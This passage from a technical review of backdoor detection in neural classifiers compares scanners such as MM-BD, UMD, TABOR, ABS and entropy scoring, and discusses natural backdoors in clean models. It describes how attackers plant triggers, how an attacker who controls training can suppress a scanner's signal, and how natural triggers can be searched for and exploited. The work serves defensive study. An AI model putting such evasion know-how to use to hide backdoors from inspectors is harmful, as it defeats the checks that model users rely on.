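MM-BD does not search for a trigger at all, so it does not have to assume how the attacker inserts one. It examines the model's raw outputs, or logits, the numbers for each class that the model converts into probabilities. For class c, it looks for the input x that maximises

g_c(x) − max g_k(x), with k ranging over all other classes

where g_c is the logit of class c. This is the largest margin by which class c can beat its closest rival on any input with valid pixel values. The scanner starts from 30 images of random noise, improves each by gradient ascent and keeps the best result. It needs no clean images, and the input it finds doesn't have to look like anything.

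Wang and colleagues expect the target class to have an unusually large margin because the network overfits to the trigger. Real images of a class such as birds vary in species, pose and lighting, but the trigger is nearly the same in every altered training image. Overfitting to this repeated pattern raises the target logit and lowers the others.

They illustrate the idea with a linear model that classifies every training image, clean or altered, with a margin of at least τ. Let x be an image of victim class s, v the trigger added to it, and t the target class. The clean image must favour class s, and the altered image must favour class t:

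g_s(x) − g_t(x) ≥ τ

g_t(x + v) − g_s(x + v) ≥ τ

In a linear model without constant terms, g(x + v) = g(x) + g(v). Adding the two lines cancels everything that depends on x and leaves

g_t(v) − g_s(v) ≥ 2τ

The trigger has to cancel the evidence for the true class and then build up the same margin for the target. If an image's stop-sign score is 5 higher than its speed-limit score, a sticker that makes the speed-limit score 5 higher must shift the difference by 10. This argument makes a large target margin plausible but does not prove that a deep network will have one. It also compares the target only with the victim class, while the MM-BD score compares it with every other class.

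MM-BD leaves out the largest margin, fits a Gamma distribution to the rest, and calculates an order-statistic p-value with K − 1 as the exponent. Wang and colleagues report these rates on CIFAR-10 for different significance levels:

| Significance level | False positive rate | True positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 91.3% |
| 0.02 | 11.3% | 88.0% |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 85.3% |
| 0.005 | 0% | 82.3% |

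At the 5% significance level, MM-BD flagged 4 of 30 clean models (13.3%) in the paper's main results, more than twice the intended rate. The zero in the last row is not very precise, since a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would still raise no alarms on 30 clean models about one time in seventeen.

Wang and colleagues attribute the excess on CIFAR-10 to the null distribution, which the scanner must fit to only nine margins. Suppose the margins of clean models follow an exponential distribution, the simplest kind of Gamma distribution, and the scanner estimates its mean from every class except the top one, without a conditional fit. A test at the 5% level would then flag about 17% of clean ten-class models, but only about 7% of clean 100-class models. Nine values give a poor estimate of the mean, and leaving out the largest makes the estimate too low. Consistent with this, MM-BD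 raised no false alarms on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset.

The road signs have 43 classes, yet MM-BD still flagged 10% of clean models. Wang and colleagues think this happened because some signs have far more training images than others, which can make a clean model overconfident about the common ones. To test this, they trained clean models on 1,000 images for each of nine CIFAR-10 classes and a larger number for trucks. MM-BD worked with a moderate surplus of truck images but raised false alarms when the surplus was severe. Unequal class sizes cannot explain the detections in general, though. When Wang and colleagues poisoned a training set but kept 4,000 images in every class, MM-BD still detected the backdoor, with a p-value of 0.00000027.

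Wang and colleagues also trained a clean model with an extra term in its objective that rewarded a large margin for the truck class. The model had a normal accuracy of 91.4% but a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹. They consider this case unlikely in practice because an honest developer has no reason to train a model this way. Still, a tiny p-value shows only that a margin is unusual for that model, and a backdoor is one of several possible causes.

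An attacker who controls the training can hide a real backdoor. Wang and colleagues penalised a large margin for the target class and rewarded large margins for the others. The trigger still worked on 96% of images, while the p-value rose to 0.34. The model lost some accuracy, and a single pass over the data took almost 11 hours of computing.

### UMD: models with several target classes

Like the MAD test, MM-BD has nothing to compare with if every class is a target. PT-RED has a related problem because it leaves out only as many pairs as one target class can have. UMD is for attacks in which a single trigger sends different victim classes to different targets. It first works out which pairs belong together.

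It finds a candidate trigger for each pair of classes and tests it on all the other pairs. If an attacker's trigger makes the model classify cats as dogs and ships as planes, the candidate found for cats and dogs should also make it classify ships as planes. In a clean model, a pattern that exploits the likeness between cats and dogs is not especially likely to affect ships. Xiang and colleagues call the share of another pair's images that a candidate changes in this way its transferability. They prove that, for a perfect attack and a perfect search, a candidate for one backdoor pair transfers to another backdoor pair at least as well as it does to an ordinary pair.

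UMD then builds a group of suspect pairs. It starts with two pairs whose triggers transfer strongly to each other and adds one pair at a time, allowing each victim class only once because a single trigger cannot send the same class to two targets. At each group size, it computes the average transfer between each member and the rest of the group and takes the lowest of these averages. It then subtracts the highest average transfer from the group to any pair outside it, and keeps the group with the largest difference. Without the subtraction, UMD would nearly always choose only the two pairs with the strongest mutual transfer, even if the attack involved many more.

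This procedure finds a group in clean models too, so UMD still has to test whether the group's triggers are unusually small. It takes the reciprocal of every trigger's size and calculates

score = (median inside the group − median outside) / (1.4826 · MAD outside)

UMD computes the median and MAD from the pairs outside the suspect group, so they are not distorted by backdoor pairs if UMD has found all of those pairs. Within the group it uses the median, so one natural backdoor is not enough to raise an alarm. In a ten-class model with ten suspect pairs, 80 pairs remain outside the group, and the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is 3.22.

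Grouping greatly reduced false alarms on the ten clean CIFAR-10 models. The plain MAD test on pairs flagged all ten, a version that used transferability without forming a group flagged six, and UMD flagged one. UMD's false alarm rate was still between 10% and 20% on three sets of images, above the intended 5%. This may be because the threshold assumes a normal distribution, while reciprocals of trigger sizes tend to have a long right tail. PT-RED uses a Gamma distribution for this reason.

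The transfer test can also fail. An attack on a single pair has no second backdoor pair to transfer to, so UMD relies on collateral damage to other classes. Xiang and colleagues found that using more clean images in the search can make the test less reliable, because the candidates may pick up real features of the target class. Such features also work on other victim classes, so ordinary pairs with the same target can look like parts of one attack.

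## Scoring a trigger on shape and effect as well as size

A significance test only measures how unusual a candidate is on the chosen score. In the point-cloud experiment, Xiang and colleagues removed all four false alarms by changing the score and keeping the test. Guo and colleagues took a similar approach to image patches in *TABOR*, keeping the MAD test but scoring each candidate on its shape and its effect on the model as well as its size. They also changed the search to return fewer false candidates.

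### Four faults and four penalties

Guo and colleagues trained a clean and an infected road-sign classifier and ran the ordinary trigger search on both. Many false candidates were scattered across the image or far too large. Others were compact and of a plausible size but covered the sign itself. The candidate for the attacker's target class lay over the planted trigger but included irrelevant pixels around it.

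For each fault, TABOR adds a penalty to the search objective. As before, m is the mask, δ is the pattern, x is a clean image and t is the class under test. The symbol y is now the true class of x.

- For candidates that are too large, the penalty is λ₁·E(m) + λ₂·E((1 − m)·δ). E is the elastic net, which adds the L1 norm to another measure of size, the L2 norm. The second part discourages leftover colour outside the mask.
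- For scattered candidates, it is λ₃·s(m) + λ₄·s((1 − m)·δ), where s adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels.
- For candidates that cover the object, it is λ₅·loss(y, f((1 − m)·x)). The scanner blacks out the masked pixels, and the penalty is small if the network still recognises the object.
- For padded candidates, it is λ₆·loss(t, f(m·δ)). The network receives the trigger on an otherwise black image, and the penalty is small if this is enough to produce class t.

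The idea for the last penalty comes from methods that explain a network's decision by looking for the smallest part of the input that still produces it. If a trigger causes the misclassification, it should be that part.

The six weights λ₁ to λ₆ start small. If the candidate trigger makes the network misclassify inputs often enough, the scanner multiplies all six by a fixed factor; otherwise, it divides them by that factor. It repeats this until the penalties stop changing.

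The scanner applies the penalties to every class, and they affect which pattern the search returns. They help when the target class is the only one with a compact pattern that works away from the object. If an uninfected class has one too, the penalties lead the search to it, and the candidate looks more like a planted trigger than it would without them. The scanner therefore still needs a score to compare the finished candidates.

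### The five-part score

For a square image with sides of d pixels, the score is

A = log(area / d²) + log(roughness / (d(d − 1))) − log(acc_att) − log(acc_crop) − log(acc_exp)

The area is the number of pixels that the candidate covers. The roughness is s again, this time for an on/off version of the candidate, so it counts the places where a covered pixel borders an uncovered one. The three accuracies measure the candidate's effect:

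- acc_att is the attack success rate with the trigger stamped on clean images.
- acc_crop is the share of images that the network classifies correctly after the scanner cuts the trigger out.
- acc_exp is the network's accuracy when it receives only the important features, which in TABOR means the trigger alone.

Lower scores are more suspicious. The scanner calculates the score for every class and applies the MAD test to the results.

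For example, a trigger might be a solid 6-by-6 square away from the border of a 32-by-32 image, with accuracies of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.99. The area term is log(36 / 1,024) = −3.35. The square's outline has 24 pixel edges, so the roughness term is log(24 / 992) = −3.72. The accuracies add 0.07, and the total is −7.0.

If the same 36 pixels are spread out so that none touch, each has four exposed edges. The roughness is then 144, its term is −1.93, and the total rises to −5.2. Both candidates have an L1 norm of 36, so the size test cannot distinguish them. The table adds three more solid squares, with the same accuracies except where stated.

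| Candidate | L1 norm | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6-by-6 square in a corner | 36 | −7.7 |
| 6-by-6 square away from the border | 36 | −7.0 |
| 36 isolated pixels | 36 | −5.2 |
| 12-by-12 square away from the border | 144 | −4.9 |
| 6-by-6 square over the object, acc_crop of 0.10 | 36 | −4.7 |

Size still matters a lot, as the solid 12-by-12 square looks less suspicious than the isolated pixels. Doubling the side of a square quadruples its area and doubles its outline, which adds 2.1 to the score, while halving the attack success rate adds only 0.7. If the search keeps only candidates that work on at least 99% of images, the success rate adds at most 0.01, too little to tell them apart.

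The divisors d² and d(d − 1) do not affect the verdict, because they shift all the scores from one model by the same amount.

The formula also fails in two cases, which any implementation has to handle separately. First, a candidate that covers the whole image has no outline, so its roughness is zero and its score is minus infinity, the most suspicious value possible. A photograph of a stop sign that replaces every image would get this score, although it is not evidence of a backdoor. Second, the formula counts a pixel as covered only if its mask value times its colour value is above zero. The ImageNet experiments used black squares, which would have no area if black is stored as zero.

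### Detection results on road signs and ImageNet

Guo and colleagues tested TABOR on the 43 types of road sign and on 50 classes from ImageNet. For each dataset, they trained 20 infected models and one clean model. The trigger was either a square in the top left or bottom right corner, or a Firefox logo in the top right or bottom left. Each came in five sizes, 6 to 14 pixels wide on the 32-pixel road sign images and 20 to 100 pixels wide on the 224-pixel ImageNet images.

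Guo and colleagues distinguish four outcomes: the scanner is fully correct, identifies the target class but also flags a wrong one, detects the infection but flags only wrong classes, or is wrong altogether. They report that *Neural Cleanse* missed 14 of the 20 infected road-sign models and 18 of the 20 infected ImageNet models. In another infected road-sign model it flagged only a wrong class, and it also flagged the clean road-sign model. TABOR found the target class in all 40 infected models and flagged neither clean model.

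In 2020, Guo, Wang and colleagues published a revised version, *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. It keeps only the size penalty in the search. A separate pruning step then looks for the smallest part of the candidate that still produces the target class. The score has only two terms:

A = log((‖m‖₁ − ‖m̂‖₁) / d²) − log(acc_att)

where m̂ is the mask after pruning. It measures how much of the candidate was unnecessary instead of how large the candidate is. If pruning reduces one candidate from 50 pixels to 40 and another from 120 to 60, the removed areas are 10 and 60, and the first candidate scores 1.8 lower. Guo and colleagues expect planted triggers to lose less than false candidates.

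The revised paper also applies the new score to triggers recovered by *Neural Cleanse*, which helps separate the effect of the score from that of the search. The table shows how many of 20 infected models had their target class found by each combination of search and score. The number in brackets is how many of those models also had wrongly flagged classes.

| Dataset | *Neural Cleanse* | *Neural Cleanse* triggers, new score | TABOR |
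| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Road signs | 5 (4) | 11 | 20 (5) |
| ImageNet | 2 | 15 | 20 (4) |
| LFW faces | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| YouTube Face | 15 (12) | 18 (1) | 20 (2) |

On ImageNet, the new score accounts for 13 of the 18 additional detections. On the road signs, it accounts for 6 of 15, and the other 9 also needed the improved search. These figures support the two-term score, but there is no such comparison for the five-part score. Guo and colleagues left testing each penalty's contribution to future work.

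*Neural Cleanse* performed much worse in the 2019 experiments than Wang and colleagues had reported. They could detect white squares of up to 14 by 14 pixels on the road signs, but in 2019 their method missed all five squares in the bottom right corner, including one of only 6 by 6 pixels. Differences in training or search settings may explain the gap. TABOR's advantage over a well-tuned *Neural Cleanse* could therefore be smaller than it appears in the table.

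### Too few clean models

The 2019 experiments tested TABOR on two clean models, one per dataset, and it raised no false alarms. A scanner that flags three quarters of clean models would do the same one time in sixteen. The revised version has five clean models, one per dataset, and TABOR again raised no false alarms.

Wrongly flagged classes in infected models suggest what a larger test of clean models might find. TABOR flagged extra classes in 5 of 20 road-sign models, 4 of 20 ImageNet models and 2 of 20 YouTube Face models. In a clean model, one such flag would be a false alarm. If clean models produced these flags at the same rates, the chance of all five clean models passing would still be 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 54%. Their passing is therefore compatible with a false alarm rate of 20% or more on some datasets.

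Guo and colleagues defend the extra flags by arguing that a missed backdoor does more harm than an unnecessary repair, and that repairing additional classes is quick and does not reduce security. Neither this argument nor the similar one in *Neural Cleanse* is evidence of how often the scanner would reject a clean model. Later benchmarks with many more clean models are better for estimating that rate.

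The tests also match TABOR's assumptions about the attacker. Guo and colleagues consider only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners of an image, because a trigger in the middle might hide the object and attract attention. All 40 of their infected models had triggers in corners. The five-part score also favours corners, because the border of the image does not count towards the trigger's outline. If an attacker put the same square over the digits on a speed-limit sign, cutting it out could leave the network unable to read the sign. The last row of the earlier table shows this effect. The square there scores −4.7 but would have scored −7.0 elsewhere.

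Area and roughness are also of little use for scoring triggers that change an image's style. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, gives these as an example of triggers that size-based methods miss.

In tests with two triggers, TABOR found both when they led to different classes but only one when they led to the same class. After Guo and colleagues repaired the backdoor it had found, a new scan found the other trigger in the road-sign model but not in the ImageNet model. They also changed each of the six weights by a factor of about 100 on one infected road-sign model, with almost no effect on detection. The revised version searches better than *Neural Cleanse* but takes two to three times as long.

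### How closely the recovered mask matches

Guo and colleagues measure the fidelity of a recovered trigger by comparing its mask m with the planted mask p:

precision = ‖m · p‖₁ / ‖m‖₁

recall = ‖m · p‖₁ / ‖p‖₁

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the recovered mask that lies on the planted trigger, and recall is the share of the planted trigger that the mask covers. Suppose the planted trigger has 36 pixels and the recovered mask has 60 pixels, 30 of them on the trigger. Precision is then 0.50, recall is 0.83 and F1 is 0.63. These measures ignore colour, so a recovered trigger with the right mask but the wrong pattern still gets a perfect score.

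For a white 8-by-8 square in the bottom right corner of the road signs, *Neural Cleanse* had a precision and a recall of 0.58, while TABOR had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.98. Averaged over the 20 infected models, F1 on the road signs rose from 0.45 with *Neural Cleanse* to 0.64 with TABOR. On ImageNet it rose from 0.11 to 0.42, but the 0.11 includes an apparent misprint and should be about 0.08.

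The revised version gives the same TABOR averages as the earlier one on both datasets, to three decimal places, even though it describes a different search. The two papers probably report the same TABOR masks, so they should not count as independent evidence.

Dividing recall by precision gives the size of the recovered mask relative to the planted one. For *Neural Cleanse* on the road signs, this ratio is above 1 in only 6 of the 20 models. It is about 4 for two of the 6-by-6 triggers, so padding was a problem in those two cases. On ImageNet, every recovered mask that overlapped the planted trigger was less than a fifth of the trigger's size. The low F1 scores therefore came mostly from missing pixels rather than the padding that Guo and colleagues first observed.

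How accurately a scanner recovers a trigger does not always predict whether it flags the model. *Neural Cleanse* recovered the 14-by-14 square in the bottom right corner better than any other road-sign trigger, with an F1 of 0.67, but did not flag the model. It flagged a model whose trigger was a Firefox logo of the same size, although it recovered that trigger with an F1 of only 0.23.

TABOR's detections include an even poorer match. The trigger it recovered for the smallest Firefox logo in the bottom left corner of the ImageNet pictures had a precision of 0.048 and a recall of 0.011. This trigger is incorrect by Guo and colleagues' definition, but they count the model as a successful detection in their table because the class was right.

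*TABOR* argues that recovering a trigger more faithfully leads to better repairs. After repair, the planted triggers in the road-sign models still worked 75.5% of the time on average with *Neural Cleanse*, 45.8% with *Neural Cleanse*'s triggers and the new score, and 1.5% with TABOR. But the first method had failed to find the target class in 15 of the 20 models (75%), and the second in 9 (45%). If the backdoors in those models kept working, these failures account for nearly all of the gap with TABOR, and the first two methods repaired the remaining models about as well as TABOR did.

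On ImageNet, fidelity may have mattered more. The new score with *Neural Cleanse* triggers missed 5 of 20 models and left an average attack success rate of 39.2% across all 20. By the same reasoning, the attack still worked about 19% of the time in the 15 repaired models, compared with 5.8% for TABOR.

### Attack success rate as the score

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) judges a candidate trigger by its attack success rate. It classifies a model as infected if the recovered trigger makes the model assign all the clean test images to the same class, regardless of the trigger's size. This rule would be useless after an ordinary search, because such a search keeps only patterns that work on nearly all images. ABS makes the success rate more informative by first restricting what the search can look for.

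ABS runs the network on a clean image and records the activation of every neuron. It then varies the activation of one neuron, keeps the others in the same layer fixed, and records how the outputs change. A neuron is suspicious if some range of activation raises one class far above the rest for every clean image. Some ordinary neurons raise several classes at once, so ABS ranks neurons by how much more they raise their top class than the runner-up.

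In an example from the paper, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a normal image. Raising the activation to 70 increases the output for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2 and changes the model's prediction. ABS therefore searches for an input pattern that raises the neuron's activation to 70, then stamps the pattern on the other clean images. Liu and colleagues expect the search to fail for most ordinary neurons because their activations depend on those of other neurons and cannot rise alone.

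This restriction is meant to keep the search away from natural features. In one infected CIFAR-10 model, a yellow rectangle turned every image into an airplane. Liu and colleagues found that *Neural Cleanse* recovered something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs and a wing-like shape in the other 40%, depending on the random starting point. For the uninfected deer class, it produced an antler-like shape.

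ABS does not compare classes, so it can work on a model with only two classes or with many infected classes. In Liu and colleagues' tests on 177 infected and 144 clean models, it detected over 90% of infected models in most settings with one clean image per class. However, it assumes that one neuron is enough to raise the target class's output and that the trigger works on images of every class. A backdoor with a single victim class breaks the second assumption.

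A high success rate also does not show how the pattern came to work. Liu and colleagues scanned 30 downloaded models of unknown history and found suspicious behaviour in at least one, but they could not tell from the score whether an attacker was responsible. *EX-RAY* tries to reduce the false alarms that ABS raised on TrojAI contest models.

### The entropy score

*Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (Harikumar, Le and colleagues, 2020) describes a scanner that looks for one patch that makes the network's outputs for all images as similar as possible, with a penalty on the patch's size. This search doesn't require choosing a target class, so the scanner runs it once per model instead of once per class. Scanning ten road-sign models took about two hours, compared with more than nine for *Neural Cleanse*.

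The scanner then stamps the recovered patch on the clean images and counts how often the network predicts each class. If pᵢ is the share of images assigned to class i, the score is the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂(pᵢ)

A low entropy in the predicted classes is suspicious. The entropy is zero if every image ends up in the same class, and log₂(10), or about 3.32, if ten classes are predicted equally often.

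The threshold comes from an assumption about the attack. Suppose a trigger works on all but a share ε of the images. The entropy is highest if the failures are spread evenly over the other C − 1 classes, so for a real trigger

H ≤ −(1 − ε) · log₂(1 − ε) − ε · log₂(ε / (C − 1))

With ten classes and a success rate of 99%, the limit is 0.014 + 0.098 = 0.112. With 43 classes it is 0.135. The user needs only the number of classes and a minimum success rate to calculate it. This guarantees that a sufficiently effective trigger will fall below the threshold if the search finds it, but it does not limit how often a clean model will also fall below the threshold.

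Harikumar and colleagues tested the score on 50 clean and 50 infected models for each of two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the infected models scored at most 0.01 and the clean ones at least 2.55. On the road signs, the figures were 0.011 and 4.85, and the scanner made no errors on either dataset. *Neural Cleanse* also found every infected model, but its F1 of 0.68 on the road signs implies that it flagged about 47 of the 50 clean models. On CIFAR-10, it flagged about four clean models.

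This is a much larger test of clean models than TABOR's, but the networks were small, with two convolutional and two dense layers, and classified only 67% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The clean models had an average entropy of 3.0, while a patch with no effect would give roughly 3.3, so the recovered patches hardly changed the predictions. Harikumar and colleagues conclude that clean models have no universal trigger for the search to find, but the search may have been too weak to find one.

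The recovered patch may also differ from the planted one. From 50 random starting points, the search usually found four to six groups of patches in each infected model. All worked equally well on the target class, but only some resembled the original. Harikumar and colleagues measured fidelity using the closest match of the 50, but a customer who has never seen the trigger cannot tell which patch that is.

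Entropy also misses some triggers that work perfectly. An all-to-all attack leaves the predictions of a ten-class model as evenly spread as before, so the entropy stays at 3.32. A backdoor with only one victim class lowers it only slightly, to 3.12.

### False candidates that pass

The scores differ in which false candidates they can reject:

| False candidate | Size alone | TABOR's five-part score | Attack success rate | Entropy |
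| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far too large | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| Small in total but scattered | No | Yes | No | No |
| Covers the object | No | Yes | No | No |
| Works on only some images | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Small, compact and works on nearly all images | No | No | No | No |

The last row is the difficult case because these scores give little reason to reject a pattern like the toaster sticker made by Brown and colleagues, which is compact, leaves the banana visible and works across many images. TABOR's test, which puts the trigger on a blank background, does not help, because a pattern that strongly suggests the target class may work even better without a competing object.

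*Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks* (Harikumar, Rana and colleagues, 2022), a later paper from the group that developed the entropy score, supports this concern. The group ran the 2020 scanner on a clean CIFAR-10 model with a deeper architecture and about 94% accuracy, and the scanner classified the model as infected. They conclude that a large, complex network can have a trigger that works across images even if nobody planted one. A single model can't give a false alarm rate, but the result contradicts the earlier claim about clean models.

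The new scanner restricts the search further. It finds a small patch for each image and each possible target class, then tests whether the patch transfers to a separate set of images. It flags a class if any of its patches has an entropy below a threshold set for a 90% success rate. The scanner correctly classified one clean and two infected models for each of four datasets.

The scanner was much less reliable at identifying the target classes. Harikumar and colleagues had infected about 70% of the road-sign classes and 30% of the people in YouTube Face. The scanner's F1 score for identifying these classes was 0.81 and 0.77 in the two road-sign models, and 0.43 and 0.46 in the two face models. Flagging every class would have scored 0.82 for road signs and 0.46 for faces. They explain that a shortcut to one class also helps to reach similar classes, so a trigger planted for one road sign can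 make similar signs look infected.

Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. With a required success rate of 99%, the F1 for the road signs with the smaller trigger fell to 0.28, because the scanner missed most of the infected classes. At 80%, it rose to 0.82, but flagging every class would give the same score.

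## Natural backdoors in clean models and what counts as a false alarm

The scores described so far are less reliable for a pattern that is small, compact and works on nearly every image. If a clean model responds to such a pattern, it has a natural backdoor. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, define this as a weakness in a normally trained model that someone can exploit by applying the same change to any input. The model then assigns the input to a different class, while a person still recognizes the original class.

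One definition of a backdoor, planted or natural, has four conditions. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, the trigger must produce the intended class, the same trigger must work on most of the victim's inputs, and it must not change how a person would classify them. None of these conditions concerns how the backdoor came about. A planted backdoor and a natural one can behave the same way. They differ in whether somebody tampered with the training data or the model.

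### Two clean models that look infected

In *EX-RAY*, Liu and colleagues show a patch that makes a clean, downloaded ImageNet model classify 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, which are small sparrows. The patch is 25 by 25 pixels and sits in the top left corner. When enlarged, it shows features of a junco, such as an eye and a beak.

Another example is a clean model from the second round of the TrojAI contests, which classifies artificial traffic signs. Two of its classes are blue octagons that differ only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS, a scanner that starts from single neurons, found a patch that turns one sign into the other and resembles the symbol on the target sign. Both ABS and *Neural Cleanse* report this model as infected because the patch is about as small as a planted trigger.

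### Why clean models have natural backdoors

In both examples the two classes resemble each other. A model has to rely on the symbol to tell the octagons apart, so a patch that adds the symbol can change its prediction. Liu and colleagues consider natural backdoors of this kind inevitable.

Biased training data can also cause natural backdoors. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow if every cow in its training pictures stands on grass. Liu and colleagues suspect this kind of bias when a natural backdoor connects two classes that look nothing alike to a person.

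Tao and colleagues tested the influence of the data by moving triggers between models. They searched for triggers that worked on three clean CIFAR-10 models at once, then tried them on five others. Most still worked on more than 70% of images, compared with about 10% by chance. *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, a later version of the study by Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), added three models trained on different random samples of 80% of the data. A trigger found on one of these models worked on the others 81% to 96% of the time. Models evidently learn similar weaknesses from similar data, but that doesn't prove the data are biased, because triggers based on real differences between classes would also transfer between models.

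The type of network also matters. The later study compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small tiles. One trigger found on the transformer showed features of the target class and worked on 80% of images on the transformer and 72% on ResNet-50. The triggers found on ResNet-50 looked like random pixels and rarely worked on the transformer.

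Some false candidates arise because the scanner has too few clean images to constrain the search. The junco patch would fail a 99% requirement on a large sample of hummingbirds. On ten pictures chosen at random, it has a 0.78^10 chance, or 8%, of working on all of them, and on five pictures the chance is 29%. The risk is higher in practice because the search fits the patch to the same images the scanner uses to judge it. More images would eliminate many of these candidates, but they would not help with the octagons if the symbol works on nearly every picture of the sign.

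### How common they are

Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean models in the second TrojAI round have natural backdoors that are hard to tell from planted ones. Any such estimate depends on how large a trigger the scanner allows. The planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner has to allow triggers of up to 3,200 pixels to catch them all. At that limit, ABS raised false alarms on more than 400 clean models, over 72% of the total.

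Tao and colleagues searched for natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315. Forty of the models classify images, 14 classify text and two analyse compiled programs. The 2024 version of the paper leaves out the two compiled-program models but still reports 315 backdoors. For each known kind of planted trigger, they searched for a natural trigger of the same form. The search rewarded misclassification and added a penalty that rose steeply as the trigger approached a size limit. They used 100 images for most searches on CIFAR-10 models and 300 on ImageNet models, and tried five or six random target classes and three to five random pairs of classes. They counted a natural backdoor as valid if its trigger was no larger than the planted trigger of the same kind.

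They then measured how often each trigger worked on the whole test set. These are averages for some of the universal triggers in 20 clean CIFAR-10 models:

| Kind of trigger | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Half of the image replaced with another picture | 99.95% |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 95.5% |
| Fixed patch | 88.3% |
| Photo filter | 68.0% |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 57.7% |
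| Slight warping | 31.5% |

Tao and colleagues call a 57.7% success rate reasonable but take 31.5% to mean that clean models have no natural warping backdoors. Scanners usually use a higher threshold. The best patch in any of the 20 models worked on 95.5% of test images, so no patch would meet the 99% requirement of *Neural Cleanse* on a large sample.

The first row is doubtful for another reason. If half of a car picture shows an airplane, a person may no longer see just a car, so the fourth condition may not hold. Such triggers count because Tao and colleagues use the size limit in place of human judgement, and the planted version also covers half the image.

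Their most convincing example is a patch for VGG16, a standard ImageNet model from the official PyTorch website. The patch changes about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, and sends 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. The planted patch they compare it with covers five times the area. Adding the single word "tomatoes" made a clean film-review classifier misjudge 90% of the test reviews.

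A patch scanner would not flag most of these 315 backdoors. On the same models, *Neural Cleanse* found 24 natural backdoors, ABS found 53 and a third scanner found 65, all of them patches. The total of 315 is therefore a better measure of how many ways a clean model can be fooled than of how many false alarms to expect.

### Whether the alarm is false

Liu and colleagues consider an alarm about a clean model false because nobody tampered with the model. They argue that its maker should not take the blame for two birds looking alike. They want backdoor scanners to have a low rate of false alarms, as virus scanners do. They also think that nobody should use a model with a planted backdoor, but that a user who knows about a natural one can keep the model and take precautions. To help such users, they suggest that developers publish how similar a model's classes are.

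Tao and colleagues compare backdoors to software security flaws, which an attacker can exploit whether they were planted deliberately or created by mistake. An attacker who has a copy of a clean model and a few images can search for a natural trigger without poisoning anything. On this view, an alarm caused by a natural trigger is correct, because the model has a weakness.

The octagons are a poor example for Tao and colleagues. If the patch covers the original symbol, the sign carries something like the target's symbol, and a person might also read it as the target sign. If so, the fourth condition fails and the patch is not a backdoor even by their definition.

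The hummingbird case is harder to judge. An attacker could use the patch, because a person still sees a hummingbird with a small mark in the corner. But the model's maker did nothing wrong, and another accurate bird classifier may well have the same weakness.

The VGG16 patch works on images of all kinds, so similarity between two classes cannot explain it. This vulnerability may not be inevitable. When Tao and colleagues retrained a clean CIFAR-10 model on images stamped with natural patches, the patch success rate fell from 95% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. Triggers that replace half the image still worked every time.

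Both views are reasonable because they suit different decisions. Someone deciding whether to trust a supplier needs to know if the supplier's model was clean, while someone installing the model where people may try to fool it needs to know whether a small patch can do so, whatever the patch's origin.

The choice also changes a scanner's measured error rates. Suppose a scanner tests 100 infected and 100 clean models. It flags 90 of the infected ones and 40 of the clean ones, and each of those 40 has a natural patch that works as a trigger. If only planted backdoors count, the false alarm rate is 40%. If natural backdoors count too, the rate is zero, but any natural backdoor in the other 60 clean models is now a miss.

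Tao and colleagues found at least one natural backdoor in every model they studied. If that holds generally, a scanner that flags every model would get a perfect score under the second standard. A useful test would have to count the backdoors found in each model, which is how Tao and colleagues compare scanners. They credit *Neural Cleanse* with 24 discoveries, all of which would be false alarms if only planted backdoors counted. A filter that discards natural triggers, such as *EX-RAY*, improves a scanner's score under that standard but lowers it under the second.

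### Clean models that many TrojAI detectors misjudged

The TrojAI contests judged detectors by whether they could identify models in which someone had planted a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call weaknesses in clean models "natural vulnerabilities" because "trojan" implies intent. To see whether such weaknesses mislead detectors, they took each team's best detector from the first twelve rounds and looked for clean models that at least half the teams had misjudged. They found 126 among 1,730 clean models, or 7%. The share was between 4% and 14% in most rounds, but rounds 2, 11 and 12 had only one or two such models each.

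In round 2, half of the best detectors failed on only 2 of 72 models, although Liu and colleagues reported natural backdoors in up to 40% of that round's clean models. Liu and colleagues counted models in which a search finds a convincing natural trigger. A natural backdoor can be easy to find without misleading most of the detectors built for the contest.

The 7% also isn't proof that these models are special. If four teams each independently misjudged 10% of clean models, two or more would misjudge the same model about 5% of the time.

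Reese and colleagues therefore used a permutation test to check whether the misjudged models had anything in common. They compared the misjudged models with 10,000 equally large random groups of clean models, one property at a time, such as the number of classes. They measured how far the misjudged group's values lay from those of the random groups, and counted the property as significant if that distance exceeded the distance for 95% of the random groups.

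In round 4, the only significant configuration setting was the strength of adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small hostile changes to its input. The misjudged models tended to have the strongest setting. Round 5, which used text classifiers, gave the same result, but the training data also appeared to matter. Half of the 36 misjudged models were trained on one collection of grocery reviews, out of 11 datasets in use. In rounds 6 and 9, the misjudged models also tended to come from one dataset.

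A test at the 95% level will flag one in twenty irrelevant properties by chance, so the result from round 4, with six misjudged models, would mean little on its own. It is more credible because it recurred in round 5. But the trends did not appear in every round, and many clean models with the same settings raised no false alarms. Reese and colleagues do not claim that the settings caused the errors. The grocery reviews may produce natural vulnerabilities, or they may differ from the data on which the detectors work well.

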